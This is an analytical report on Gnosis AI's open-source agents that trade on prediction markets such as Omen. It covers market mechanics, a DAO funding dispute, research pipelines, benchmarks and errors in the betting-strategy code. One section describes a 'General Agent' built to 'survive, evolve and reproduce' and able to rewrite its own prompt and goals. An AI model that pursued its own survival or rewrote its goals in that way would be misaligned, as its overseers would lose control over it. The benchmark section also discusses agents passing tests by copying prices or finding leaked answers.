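# Gnosis AI and its open-source agents for trading on prediction markets

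## Gnosis, the Omen market and the case for AI traders

Gnosis AI is a team at Gnosis, the company behind the blockchain Gnosis Chain. It builds open-source software agents that research questions about the future and bet on the answers. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Programs stored on it, called contracts, can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules.

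The team's code is in two repositories. The first, prediction-market-agent-tooling, contains shared code for reading markets, running agents, sizing bets and keeping records. The second, prediction-market-agent, contains the agents. Gnosis reports over 60 agents in the project's documentation, ranging from one that tosses a coin to ones that search the web and consult a large language model.

The agents trade mainly on Omen, a prediction market on Gnosis Chain where people bet in xDai, a currency pegged to the US dollar. Gnosis also lists connections to Polymarket, a much larger market that uses cryptocurrency; Manifold, which uses play money; and the forecasting site Metaculus. The code also connects to Seer, a newer market built on Gnosis's token contracts.

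### How a prediction market works

In a prediction market, people trade tokens whose payout depends on the answer to a question about the future, such as "Will Ethereum reach $10,000 in 2024?", an example the team has used. Anyone can lock one xDai in the market's contract and receive one YES token and one NO token. Once the answer is known, the token for the outcome that occurred pays one xDai and the other pays nothing. A pair is therefore always worth one xDai, and the two prices should add up to one.

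This is why people read the price as a probability. Someone who puts the chance of YES at 70% expects a YES token to pay 0.70 xDai on average, so she has reason to buy below that price and sell above it. Her trades push the price towards her estimate, and other traders push it towards theirs. The price can only be as good as the traders' information, and it may mean very little in a market with only two traders.

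A contract cannot look up the price of Ethereum or the winner of an election, so an outside source, called an oracle, has to supply the answer. Omen uses Reality.eth, where anyone can post an answer backed by a deposit and anyone who disagrees can overrule it with a larger deposit. Disputes can go to Kleros, a service in which paid jurors decide. A Kleros supporter in the Devcon forum thread *Prediction Markets Community Hub* recalls an Omen dispute over the 2020 US election with more than 2.5 million dollars at stake. When the answer is final, holders of the winning tokens redeem them for xDai.

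In a small market a buyer may wait a long time for a seller. Omen gets round this with a liquidity pool, a stock of outcome tokens against which anyone can trade at any moment. A liquidity provider, usually the market's creator, pays in (say) 10 xDai, and the pool starts with 10 YES and 10 NO tokens. A constant-product market maker then sets the price: whatever anyone trades, the number of YES tokens in the pool times the number of NO tokens stays the same, apart from fees and added funds. With x YES and y NO tokens in the pool,

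price of YES = y / (x + y)

Suppose a trader stakes b on YES and there is no fee. The contract turns the stake into b YES and b NO tokens and adds them all to the pool. It then hands over just enough YES tokens to bring the product back to xy. The pool now has y + b NO tokens, so it must keep xy/(y + b) YES tokens, and the trader gets the rest:

YES tokens bought = x + b − xy / (y + b)

For a very small stake this comes to about b(x + y)/y tokens, which is where the price formula comes from.

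In the pool of 10 YES and 10 NO tokens, YES starts at 0.50. A stake of 1 xDai buys 11 − 100/11, or 1.91, YES tokens at an average of 0.52 xDai each. The pool then holds 9.09 YES and 11 NO tokens, and the price of YES has risen to about 0.55. In a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO tokens, the same stake would buy 1.99 YES tokens and raise the price only to 0.505. Liquidity is how much traders can buy before the price moves substantially.

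The trader's winnings come out of the pool. If the answer is YES, she makes a profit of 0.91 xDai on her 1.91 tokens, and the provider, who paid in 10, gets back 9.09. If the answer is NO, she loses her stake and the provider ends with 11. A provider who faces well-informed traders should expect to lose money, and can think of the loss as a fee for a forecast.

### From Omen to Gnosis AI

Gnosis started in 2015 as a prediction market platform, according to Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025). Its most widely used prediction market product is the Conditional Token Framework, a set of open-source contracts that split a unit of currency into outcome tokens and pay out the winners. Omen runs on these contracts, as does Polymarket, the site that came to dominate the field.

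Omen itself did less well. Gnosis built it and later handed it to DXdao, an organisation whose members govern it by voting with tokens (a DAO). DXdao gave it low priority, and active development stopped in 2022, according to Venky's *Omen 2.0* (2024), a funding request from a developer who had worked with DXdao. Olas (2024), which builds its own trading agents, says user participation in Gnosis's markets was declining before the agents arrived. Olas was advertising its own remedy, but its account is consistent with the halt in development.

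Gnosis was an early backer of Olas, then called Autonolas. The Gnosis AI team and Olas put Omen's old code back online at a new address, aiomen.eth.limo, to test agents. The agent repository dates from January 2024, and Gnosis introduced the team to the public that July. Members have since explained the work at Ethereum conferences. For instance, Gabriel Fior of Gnosis presented its research on event probabilities in *AI agents on prediction markets* (2025).

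### Why the team expected agents to help

In its launch post, *Meet Gnosis AI*, Gnosis argued that a prediction market forecasts well if it has substantial liquidity and many rational participants. Liquidity gives people a reason to trade, and competition among rational traders brings the price close to the true probability. Gnosis called the participants "the crucial missing ingredient". AI agents could fill this role, because a market offers an agent both a task (a question to answer) and payment for doing it well (the money in the pool). Better forecasts would then attract more people and money, and more agents would compete for that money, in a cycle Gnosis called a flywheel.

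Much of this follows Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, whose January 2024 essay on crypto and AI is cited in the launch post. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Buterin conceded that earlier prediction markets had fallen short of their supporters' hopes. He suggested that the 2020s had something the 2010s lacked, which was participation by AIs everywhere. Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024) quotes his view that AIs will work for less than a dollar an hour. If a question has a subsidy of 50 dollars, "humans will not care enough to bid", but thousands of AIs will. The reward on any single question may be tiny, but building an AI that predicts well in general could earn millions, because the builder can use it on every question.

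Under the constant-product rule, the reward is small. Suppose the 50 dollars funds a pool of 50 YES and 50 NO tokens, and a trader knows that the true probability of YES is 0.90. She does best by buying YES tokens until the price reaches 0.90. She spends 100 dollars on 133.3 tokens, for an expected profit of 20 dollars. If the true probability is 0.60, she can expect to make at most about one dollar. Few people would research a question for one dollar, but a program might if it costs well under a dollar to run.

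Buterin did not think every combination of AI and crypto was as promising. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* reports that he considered it safest to leave an existing mechanism roughly as it was and let AIs become the players. He thought it hardest to build a single decentralised AI that other applications could trust. Bankless' *What Vitalik Expects from AI + Crypto* reports that he gave AIOmen, the test site, as a prime example of AIs as players, so by early 2024 he and the project were influencing each other.

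Buterin's essay on "info finance" came in November 2024, after the team's launch, and gave the idea a broader name. In the extract printed in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he proposes starting from a fact you want to know and then designing a market to draw it out of traders. Bettors make the predictions and anyone can read them for free. The forum post *How AI will save prediction markets* (2026) discusses another part of the essay, where Buterin expects AI to matter most for "micro" questions, meaning millions of small markets on decisions that individually have little consequence. By July 2025 Gnosis had adopted the term and was describing agents that watch thousands of markets around the clock and open new ones themselves. Gnosis Chain's low fees matter because an agent that hopes to earn a few cents on a bet could not afford much more. Gnosis put the cost of 100,000 units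 of computation at a hundredth of a cent.

Gnosis's second reason had more to do with judging agents than with rescuing prediction markets. In the forum post *Gnosis and Autonolas*, Gnosis argued that agents could already collect information online and that a market was a good way to "quantify" the quality of that information. An agent whose forecasts are more accurate than the market price should make money. Organisations might one day hire agents by funding markets on questions they want answered.

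The argument has two weak points. Even cheap agents will lose their stakes to the pool and to better traders unless their estimates are more accurate than the market price. Cheap labour also doesn't reduce the cost of tying up money. *How AI will save prediction markets* gives the example of a year-long contract with an expected edge of 5% when US government bonds pay 6%. A sensible trader, human or AI, would buy the bonds. Venky's *Omen 2.0* had a partial answer, a market on the US presidential election that used an interest-bearing token as its currency, so that bettors would earn a yield of almost 8 to 10% while they waited.

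At this stage, the agents were competing largely for money that Gnosis's own side supplied, though they could also win money from outside bettors. Venky wrote that the markets AI agents created on Omen received a budget for liquidity, and that GnosisDAO, the token-holders' organisation that controls Gnosis's treasury, would continue to manage liquidity for all of them. For the flywheel to work, people who wanted forecasts would have to take over paying the subsidy.

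### Presagio and funding proposal GIP-113

Nobody maintained Omen's website, so people were unlikely to visit it. From March 2024, six developers, including Venky, built Presagio, a new website for Omen that uses the same contracts. They wanted visitors to see which bets came from agents, the research behind each bet, and how the agents compared. After a first round of comments on *Omen 2.0*, Venky, Leonardo and Diogo (2024) formally asked GnosisDAO in *GIP-113* for 400,000 dollars in WXDAI (a form of xDai) and 600 GNO, the token that carries votes in the DAO. They also wanted control of the web name omen.eth. They divided the dollar sum among four milestones.

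| Milestone | Main contents | Timing | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trading and redeeming tokens, search, price history | Finished June 2024 | $100,000 |
| 2 | Labels for agents' markets and bets, related articles, wallet statistics | October 2024 | $100,000 |
| 3 | Agents' research and a leaderboard, more than two outcomes, market creation | March 2025 | $120,000 |
| 4 | Comments, watchlists, limit orders | June 2025 | $80,000 |

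Most commenters on the forum liked the idea but objected to the terms. One said the proposal listed plenty of technical deliverables but made hardly any business case. Polymarket already dominated the market, the commenter argued, and the proposal did not explain why "AI" would win people over or why Polymarket would not think of it too. The team had promised to raise the number of transactions by at least 500%, which the commenter said would be easy for a site with ten a day. Another objected that half the money was for work already finished or almost finished, and wanted the DAO to pay in instalments as the team met its targets. One criticized the developers' record with earlier grants from DXdao. Venky disputed that account and pointed to the exchange they had since launched on Gnosis Chain, which had a total trading volume of 61 million dollars.

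Ownership was the most contentious issue. Several token holders asked what GnosisDAO would get if it paid for the research and Presagio then succeeded. Venky and colleagues replied that the DAO would still own Omen, that Presagio charged no fees and had no revenue, and that it was too early to commit to giving the DAO a share of anything. They would keep the rights to the website until its first full version and then reconsider. On the business case, they said that an early product first needs users and trust, and that marketing would follow. The critics were not satisfied, and one said that half a million dollars was a lot for a first version.

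A technical commenter had a different worry, that Presagio would be a new interface to old contracts. Those contracts paid every outcome equally if a question was invalid, and they could not reopen a question that someone had answered too soon. The commenter thought Seer, then in development, might do better with more modern contracts, and that much of the work on Presagio could be wasted if the tooling library added support for Seer. A Gnosis AI developer replied that the team had moved to Presagio when the original website went down and had found its developers quick to respond. The team had also deployed its own contracts, including one where agents record their predicted probabilities and reasoning. Changing the core contracts would take careful coordination among many teams and companies, and the developer thought there was still more to gain from improving the agents and the website.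 The library later added a connection to Seer, though the agents kept trading mainly on Omen.

GIP-113 probably never came to a binding vote. GnosisDAO's monthly summaries cover votes on GIP-112 and GIP-114 in October 2024 and on GIP-114, 115 and 116 in November, but they don't mention GIP-113 in either month, or in January or February 2025. GnosisDAO counted 27 proposals published in 2024, of which 24 reached Snapshot, the site where token holders vote, so a few stopped at the forum. In July 2025, Gnosis wrote that a DAO proposal, GIP-113, had "backed" Presagio. That might mean the developers got their grant, though no published vote tally confirms that, and it could as easily refer to the proposal itself. By then Presagio was live, and Gnosis was inviting outside developers to open markets on it.

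## How an agent chooses a question and estimates a probability

Most of the team's trader agents run on the tooling library and differ mainly in how they answer a question. The library's source code, published in Gnosis' *Deploy Module*, shows each step of a run.

### One run of a trader agent

At the start of a run on Omen, the library checks that the agent's wallet holds enough xDai for transaction fees and stops the run if it doesn't. Otherwise, it redeems the agent's winnings from earlier bets. Omen doesn't pay winners automatically, so the agent couldn't use that money for new bets without this step.

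Next the library fetches up to 1,000 open markets, starting with those that close soonest. This order probably suits an agent with little money, since it gets its stakes back quickly. The library works down the list until the agent has answered a set number of questions, one by default. Before each market, it tops up the agent's money for fees if necessary and checks that the agent can afford 1.01 times its largest possible bet.

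Each market then has to pass several checks. The library skips any market the agent has bet on in the past 24 hours. On Manifold it should also skip markets priced below 1% or above 99%, where Manifold doesn't accept bets. However, the code compares the probability with 1 and 99, while the rest of the library treats it as a fraction between 0 and 1. This seems to reject every Manifold market, unless an agent replaces the check with its own.

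The last two checks use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, and are left until the end because they cost money. Their prompts are in Gnosis' *Tools Module*. One prompt tells the model to judge whether the question is predictable. The question should be specific, have a clear time frame and concern a future event, and someone should probably be able to Google the answer afterwards.

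The other prompt asks whether the question is invalid, which covers three kinds of question:

- Questions that could reward violence. The prompt's example is a market on whether Donald Trump will be alive on a certain date, since someone could bet on NO and kill him. A market on deaths from COVID-19 is fine, because viruses don't bet.
- Questions with a date relative to today, such as "in the next 14 days", because the answer depends on when you read them.
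- Questions about moral values, such as whether it is ethical to eat meat.

This check also protects the agent's money. If a question is invalid, all outcomes pay out equally, so an agent that bought YES at 0.80 would get back only 0.50, however good its forecast.

Both prompts instruct the model to reason before answering yes or no, and the code uses only that answer. Neither prompt includes today's date, so the model has to guess whether an event is still in the future. If caching is on, the library keeps each verdict indefinitely, so a question that passed before the event will pass again after it, as long as the market is still open. The library can also check for questions that make sense only with their longer description, but the default filter doesn't use this check. The omission could matter because much of the agents' published code gives the model only the question.

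If a question passes, the agent returns a probability, a confidence and usually an explanation. If the agent has no answer, the library moves on to the next market. Otherwise, the agent's betting strategy turns the answer into trades. Before sending the trades, the library checks again that the market is open for trading, because research takes time and liquidity providers can withdraw their money at any moment.

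### Storing predictions

After each market, the library stores the prediction and any trades. Long explanations would be expensive to keep in the team's prediction contract on Gnosis Chain, so the library can upload an agent's result as a file to IPFS, a file-sharing network that computes a file's address from its contents. The contract then presumably needs to hold only the address. An edited version of the explanation would have a different address. The file stays available only while someone hosts it, and the library includes a function for withdrawing it.

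Gnosis also keeps predictions and trades in an ordinary database, and can log each run in Langfuse, a service for tracing what a language-model program did. The library can later match a bet to the run that produced it if the two are at most 20 minutes apart, so developers can read the reasoning behind a losing bet. Outsiders can use the public record to score the probabilities, which is more informative than counting wins because forecasts of 55% and 95% count as the same win if YES occurs.

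### The three base classes and the coin-flip agent

The library divides this work among three base classes, which are templates that a developer extends with new code.

| Class | What it provides | What the developer must write |
|---|---|---|
| DeployableAgent | Set-up, tracing, and repeated runs at a chosen interval | The whole run |
| DeployablePredictionAgent | Fetching, filtering and storing, without bets | A method that answers a question |
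| DeployableTraderAgent | The same, plus balance checks, bet sizing and trading | A method that answers a question |

By default, a prediction agent works on Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities without buying anything. A trader agent works on Omen, Manifold, Polymarket and Seer. Developers can write a method that handles only yes-or-no questions or a more general one that also handles questions with several outcomes. They can replace any of the defaults, including the filters and the order of the markets.

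The smallest example is the coin-flip agent. Gnosis Labs' developer guide, *Creating a new trader agent*, starts with it, and Gnosis' *Simple Agents* prints its core code, which is a few lines long. The agent accepts every market, which skips the filters and their cost, and picks YES or NO at random. It reports a probability of 1 or 0, a confidence of 0.5 and the explanation "I flipped a coin to decide."

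The coin-flip agent should be right about half the time, so it is a baseline for the share of questions an agent gets right. Its probability forecasts are worse than those of a forecaster who knows nothing and always gives 50%. That forecaster would have a squared error of 0.25 on every question, while the coin-flip agent averages 0.5.

Another small agent, the Known Outcome Agent, uses an older GPT-4 model to look for open markets whose answer is already known. For instance, a deadline may have passed while people can still trade. If the model finds the answer, the agent reports a probability of 1 or 0 with full confidence. It ignores markets with less than 5 dollars of liquidity and those where the price is already above 95%. Such an agent can make money by correcting out-of-date prices, without forecasting anything.

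### How the Prophet agents research a question

The Prophet agents do much more work before they answer. Their research method comes from Prediction Prophet, an open-source program written outside Gnosis. Gnosis' archived repository *Prediction Prophet Deployment* (April 2024) lists the program under the account name polywrap but links to it under agentcoinorg, so the original developers seem to have moved it from one account to the other. Gnosis connected Prediction Prophet's research code to its own betting code and tried it with many language models.

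agentcoinorg's *Prediction Prophet* uses the example "Will Twitter implement a new misinformation policy before the 2024 elections?" The program first asks a language model to write search queries about the question, and then to rank them and keep the most relevant. It runs each query through Tavily, a search service for AI programs, and downloads the text of the pages it finds.

The pages may be too long for one prompt, so the program cuts them into chunks. It turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. For each query, it selects the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's and compiles them into a report. A model uses the report in a separate call to estimate the probability of YES, and it also returns a confidence between 0 and 1 and its reasons. The betting code can use the confidence to reduce the size of a bet.

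According to Gnosis's documentation, the Prophet agents use five queries and read at least five sites by default. A class reference in the same documentation lists three as the default for both, but it also describes three as a reduction from the default, so five is more likely. Both pages look machine-generated from the code, and the code they reproduce is probably more reliable than their commentary.

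The main agent uses GPT-4o for both research and prediction, but at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. A model gives each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of text) a probability p, and a temperature of T changes these in proportion to

p^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it picks them with those probabilities. At 0.7, the first word's probability rises to about 0.88, and at 0 the model always picks the first word.

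Research runs at a temperature of 0.7, which Gnosis calls "creative". Some variety is useful here because five nearly identical queries would find much the same pages. Prediction runs at a temperature of 0.0, so that the same report gives nearly the same probability each time. If an agent returned 0.60 on one run and 0.75 on the next from the same evidence, it might buy and then sell for no good reason.

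A temperature of 0 makes the model's answers repeatable, but it doesn't correct errors such as overconfidence. For questions whose answer is a number, Gnosis has the prediction model answer five times at a temperature of 0.7 and combines the results. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, accepted only a temperature of 1, so the o1 agent uses that for both stages.

The prediction can be no better than the research report it is based on. The original developers knew where the research was weak, and their list of possible improvements includes judging the credibility of sources, checking strong claims with further searches, and repeating the research when the first attempt leaves gaps. Without these steps, false claims from a confidently written article could enter the report unchecked.

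### Cheaper and news-triggered variants

To spend less on Tavily searches, Gnosis made a variant of the GPT-4o agent that uses three queries and at least three sites, with the same models and temperatures. This variant has fewer chances to find the one article that answers a question.

Another variant, the news-triggered agent, returns to a market only if there has been relevant news since its last trade, whereas the standard agent may return after 24 hours even without news. The news-triggered agent also starts with the newest markets, where the price has had the least time to absorb information, and spaces its trades so that it makes at most four over a market's life.

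To find out, the library fetches up to three articles from Tavily and uses GPT-4o to check whether each describes a development after that trade that could notably affect the outcome. A new article may report only old facts, so GPT-4o must give the date of the development itself. The library stops at the first relevant article and reuses the result for up to a day. According to a comment in the code, GPT-4o-mini wasn't good enough for this task and the o1 models cost too much.

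Most of the models in the Prophet code date from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The newest are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, which Gnosis put into agents still named after the older o1-preview and o1-mini. All of these are now well behind the best models, so the agents' results may understate how well the same design could perform with current models.

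### The General Agent

A Prophet agent always follows the same sequence, but the team also built an agent that chooses its own actions. Gnosis' *Introducing the General Agent* asks whether an agent could behave "like a living organism on-chain, which tries to survive, evolve and reproduce". To survive, the agent had to earn money, because an agent with an empty wallet can't pay transaction fees. The team's first idea was to have it bet on Omen.

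The agent runs on Microchain, an open-source framework that lets a language model call functions. A developer writes each function with a short description and examples of its inputs. The model reads the list and chooses a call, such as one that checks its balance or buys YES tokens. The program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model chooses again. The early functions covered betting, selling tokens and redeeming winnings. This agent extends DeployableAgent directly, so it skips the standard sequence of fetching, filtering and answering.

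Gnosis tried two prompts. One told the agent that it was a trader on prediction markets and briefly explained the job. The other told it only to learn, survive and evolve, and left it to work out the rest from its functions. The agent could also rewrite its own prompt and goals, and a later run could restore the rewritten prompt. The team expected this to make the agent more powerful in the long term.

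Gnosis's main reported result was that the agent with the general prompt could place a bet within 10 iterations, where an iteration is one round of choosing and running a function. Gnosis called this remarkable, and it shows that the model could carry out several steps in sequence without instructions. But many of the available functions were for betting, so the model was likely to try placing a bet, and doing so doesn't indicate whether the forecast was good. Gnosis had not yet determined which prompt performed better.

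The survival test was also easier than it sounds. Each run cost about $0.25 in fees to AI companies, mainly OpenAI, but the team did not discuss these fees. An agent could "survive" on Omen even if its owners paid more to run it than it earned. None of the functions described in the post would let an agent reproduce.

Gnosis' later *Microchain Agent* lists functions for searching the web, running code, sending money and posting on Twitter, and has a default limit of 50 iterations per run. Several versions start with a "just born" prompt that gives the agent very little information and leaves it to discover what it can do. Another has a goal manager, which sets the agent a goal, checks whether it succeeded and allows one retry. The goal manager's overall aim is fixed in advance as maximising long-term profit from prediction markets, which is much narrower than surviving and evolving.

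### Benchmarks and leaked answers

The library includes a benchmark because waiting for live markets to resolve is a slow way to compare agents. A developer gives several agents the same questions, and the program measures how often each agent picked the right outcome, how far its probabilities were from the market's, and how much time and money it used. For comparison, Gnosis' *Benchmark Module* includes agents that answer at random or always give the same answer.

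Open questions have no outcome yet, so the benchmark compares agents' estimates with the current price, which Gnosis' *Prediction Market Agent Tooling* calls the "wisdom of the crowd". An agent that copied the price would get a perfect score. Suppose the price is 0.60, the agent estimates 0.90 and the answer is later YES. The agent's squared error is 0.09 against the price but 0.01 against the outcome, so this test can penalise an agent for being more accurate than the crowd.

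Resolved questions avoid this problem. In a guide for hackathon participants, Gnosis suggests testing new agents on resolved Manifold questions and uses 10 questions as an example. Ten are enough to find bugs but too few to measure accuracy well. An agent that guessed by coin flip would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, but 60 or more out of 100 right only about 3% of the time.

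The larger problem is that the answer to a resolved question is already public. An agent asked to predict last year's election may find an article naming the winner. For resolved questions, the benchmark therefore calls a separate prediction method and passes it a cutoff date, the day the market opened. The agent is supposed to ignore any information from after that date.

Each developer who uses the library has to enforce the cutoff. If the developer hasn't written the restricted method, the benchmark fails with an error, which prevents an accidental unrestricted test. But nothing checks that the method actually excludes later information. The library's Tavily search function accepts an earliest date for news but no latest date, and its Google search functions have no date setting. Even with a perfect search filter, the training data of a model trained in 2024 may include the result of a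 2023 election.

The cutoff also makes the test unlike normal trading. In the test, the agent predicts as of the moment the market opened, whereas the standard run takes the markets closest to their end, when there is often more evidence and a better-informed price. An agent could therefore do well in the test and badly in trading, or the reverse.

Live markets are a better test, because neither the web nor the model's memory contains an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The hackathon guide recommends using them after the benchmark. An agent can still copy a price, however, because a search for the exact wording of a question may well lead to the same question on another prediction market.

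The guide's sample agent skips any web address containing the word "manifold", to avoid copy-paste results, according to a comment in the code. This filter would still let through Polymarket, Metaculus and news articles that quote betting odds. Developers could block more sites, since the Tavily function accepts a list of sites to exclude. Copying Polymarket's price could even be profitable on Omen if Omen's price is less accurate, but the profit would be poor evidence that the agent can forecast.

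## How a probability becomes a trade

A betting strategy decides which outcome to back and how much to stake, based on the agent's probabilities and confidence, the state of the market and any tokens the agent already holds. Gnosis separated this step from forecasting in version 0.48.6 of the tooling library, so developers can try several strategies with the same forecaster.

The class names differ between versions. The formulas below come from the library's hosted documentation, where the main Kelly class is called KellyBettingStrategy. The agents' settings come from the agent repository, which uses newer names such as FullBinaryKellyBettingStrategy. Gnosis may have fixed some of the faults described here in the newer classes.

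### Maximum accuracy and maximum expected value

The maximum-accuracy strategy bets a fixed amount on the outcome the agent rates most probable, regardless of its price. It is the library's default strategy, and the default bet is very small.

Suppose an agent estimates the probability of YES at 0.60 and the market price is 0.80. The strategy buys YES. Ignoring price impact, one xDai buys 1.25 tokens, which are worth 0.75 xDai by the agent's own estimate, so its expected loss is 25% of its stake.

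The maximum-expected-value strategy divides the agent's probability for each outcome by the market price and buys the outcome with the highest ratio. If the agent gives YES a 60% probability and the market prices YES at 0.80 and NO at 0.20, the ratios are 0.75 for YES and 2 for NO. The agent buys NO because the expected payout is twice the stake, even though it estimates a 60% chance of losing the bet. An agent can therefore lose money with accurate forecasts or make a profit with inaccurate ones.

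*Max accuracy*, a page of documentation for the agent repository, recommends the first strategy for tournaments and for testing new models. This makes sense because each bet then records the agent's best guess. One example on the page is the skew agent, which tries to exploit a general tendency for one answer to be more common than the other. It stakes 1% of its balance on each market, with a minimum of one cent, to get a sample of at least 100 bets.

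Maximum expected value can lose money when the agent's edge is small, because the stake doesn't depend on the edge. Suppose an agent estimates the probability of YES at 0.51 in the earlier pool of 10 YES and 10 NO tokens. One xDai buys YES at an average price of 0.524, so the agent loses about 2.6% on average even if its estimate is exactly right. The code doesn't require a minimum edge. Since the probabilities and the prices both add up to one, at least one outcome always has a ratio of probability to price of at least 1, so there is always something for the strategy to buy.

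It also favours long shots. An outcome that the agent puts at 2% and the market at 1% ranks above one that the agent puts at 60% and the market at 40%. An error of one percentage point in the agent's estimate would eliminate the edge on the long shot.

The documentation may make the strategy look better than it is. *Max expected value* gives an example with an estimated probability of 0.70 and a price of 0.50, and reports an expected profit of $1.10 per dollar because it counts the returned stake as profit. The correct figure is $0.40.

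### The Kelly bet

The Kelly rule sizes a bet according to the edge, choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. The logarithm is appropriate because gains and losses compound, so someone who stakes everything each time will go broke at the first loss, however good the odds.

Suppose an agent with wealth W stakes a fraction f of it on YES at a fixed price m, and the probability of YES is p. The stake buys fW/m tokens. The agent ends with W(1 − f + f/m) if the answer is YES and W(1 − f) if it is NO. Leaving out log W, which doesn't depend on f, the agent should maximise

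p log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

and therefore

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

If the probability p is below the price m, the agent buys NO instead, using 1 − p and 1 − m in place of p and m. For a probability of 0.70, a price of 0.50 and a bankroll of 5 xDai, f is 0.4, so the agent stakes 2.00 xDai.

In a liquidity pool the price rises as the agent buys, so 2.00 is too much. By the constant-product formula, an agent that stakes b in a pool of x YES and y NO tokens ends with W + x − xy/(y + b) if it wins and W − b if it loses. Maximising the expected logarithm now gives

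p·xy·(W − b) = (1 − p)(y + b)[(W + x)(y + b) − xy]

In the 10-and-10 pool this becomes 4.5b² + 130b − 200 = 0, so the stake is about 1.46 xDai, which buys about 2.74 tokens at an average price of 0.53 and raises the price to 0.57. A trader who cared only about expected profit would buy until the price reached 0.70. The Kelly bettor stops much earlier because each further xDai adds risk as well as profit.

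*Betting strategies*, another documentation page, describes Kelly as mathematically guaranteeing optimal long-term growth. This guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the true probability in the fixed-price example is 0.60, but the agent still believes it is 0.70. The agent stakes 40% of its wealth on each bet instead of the 20% it should. Every bet has a positive expected profit, but in the long run the agent's wealth shrinks by about 0.2% per bet.

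### What the library's Kelly functions compute

The library uses the maximum position, an amount the developer sets for each market, as W instead of the agent's whole wealth. An agent with 100 xDai and a maximum position of 5 xDai therefore bets as if it had only 5. This is much more cautious than true Kelly, and the caution probably helps if the agent is overconfident or has bets open in many markets.

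Gnosis provides two Kelly functions. The simplified one ignores price impact, and the hosted version uses it for markets with more than two outcomes. With confidence c, it stakes the fraction

c(p − m)·m / (1 − m)

This is the textbook fraction multiplied by the confidence c and the price m. The factor of m appears because the code divides p − m by the odds, whereas the textbook formula divides the expected profit per xDai staked, (p − m)/m, by the odds. Even at full confidence, the code stakes half the textbook amount at a price of 0.50 and a tenth of it at 0.10.

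The full function takes the pool into account. Gnosis copied it from the trading code of Valory, a company that develops Olas's agents. When the bet is on the outcome the agent considers most likely, the function's stake approaches the textbook stake as the pool grows, but it is too large in a small pool. The table gives the stakes for a maximum position of 5 xDai, full confidence and no fee.

| Pool and agent's estimate | Fixed-price Kelly | Exact pool-aware Kelly | Simplified function | Full function |
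|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 YES, 10 NO; YES at 0.70 | 2.00 on YES | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 100 YES, 100 NO; YES at 0.70 | 2.00 on YES | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 2 YES, 8 NO; YES at 0.60 | 1.25 on NO | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 200 YES, 800 NO; YES at 0.60 | 1.25 on NO | 1.24 | 0.25 | 4.71 |

The excess in the 10-and-10 pool reduces expected growth by only about 3%. The error is much larger when the agent bets against the outcome it thinks more likely, even in a large pool. If that outcome is YES, the textbook fraction for a bet on NO is (m − p)/m, but the function's stake approaches (m − p)/(1 − m) of the maximum position, up to the whole of it. In the pool of 200 YES and 800 NO tokens, the stake is nearly four times the exact Kelly amount.

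The full function also mishandles confidence. The simplified function multiplies the edge by the confidence, so lower confidence leads to a smaller bet. The full function multiplies the probability by the confidence instead. If an agent gives YES a probability of 0.70 with a confidence of 0.6, the effective probability becomes 0.42. At a price of 0.50, the function then bets 0.62 xDai on NO, even though the agent's estimate favors YES.

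In this example any confidence below about 0.71 reverses the bet. An agent whose estimate equals the market price will also bet against the outcome it considers more likely, unless its confidence is 1. Moving an uncertain estimate towards the market price would be more sensible, and the simplified function in effect does this.

The full function also handles fees oddly. With a 2% fee and a price of 0.50, an agent needs a probability above about 0.51 to expect a profit, but the function bets on YES at anything above 0.50. In the 10-and-10 example, the fee raises the stake from 1.739 to 1.744 instead of lowering it, as it should. The function stops with an error if a market charges a fixed fee per trade.

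### The price-impact cap

Developers can also cap price impact, which is the amount by which the average price paid exceeds the quoted price, divided by the quoted price. In an example from *Kelly betting*, the cap is 0.5 and the quoted price is 0.60, so the agent accepts an average price of up to 0.90.

The code finds the largest allowed stake by numerical search. It tries stakes between zero and 1,000 times the number of tokens in the pool, and looks for the one whose price impact is closest to the cap. The agent then bets this amount or the Kelly amount, whichever is smaller. Without a fee there is an exact answer. For a cap of k, the largest stake on YES is

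b = k·y(x + y) / (x − k·y)

The GPT-4o Prophet agent has a cap of 0.7. In the 10-and-10 pool, the cap would allow a stake of about 47 xDai, but it has no effect because the agent's maximum position is at most 5 dollars. It also has no effect at quoted prices above 0.59, because reaching it would require an average price above 1. The cap matters mainly for cheap tokens. In a pool of 18 YES and 2 NO tokens, where YES costs 0.10, it limits a stake on YES to 1.69 xDai.

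Gnosis also applied the cap incorrectly in the hosted version. The code always measures the price impact of buying the most likely outcome, even when Kelly buys the other one. In the earlier pool of 2 YES and 8 NO tokens, with the agent's estimate at 0.60 and a cap of 0.1, Kelly buys NO, and the cap should limit the stake to 0.26 xDai. The code instead calculates the limit for YES, which is 6.67 xDai, so the full 0.94 xDai stake goes through, with a price impact of 0.34.

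### Sizing a bet as if the prediction were certain

A hybrid strategy, MaxAccuracyWithKellyScaledBetsStrategy, buys the most likely outcome but sets the stake with the full Kelly function, replacing the agent's probability with 1. A Kelly bettor who is certain of winning stakes everything, so at full confidence the hybrid stakes the maximum position. At lower confidence it stakes less, at least at first.

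The estimated probability therefore does not affect the size of the bet, although *Max accuracy* describes the strategy as accounting for how far the prediction differs from the market. In the 10-and-10 pool with a maximum of 5 xDai, a confidence of 0.8 leads to a stake of 2.73 xDai, and a confidence of 0.5 leads to no bet.

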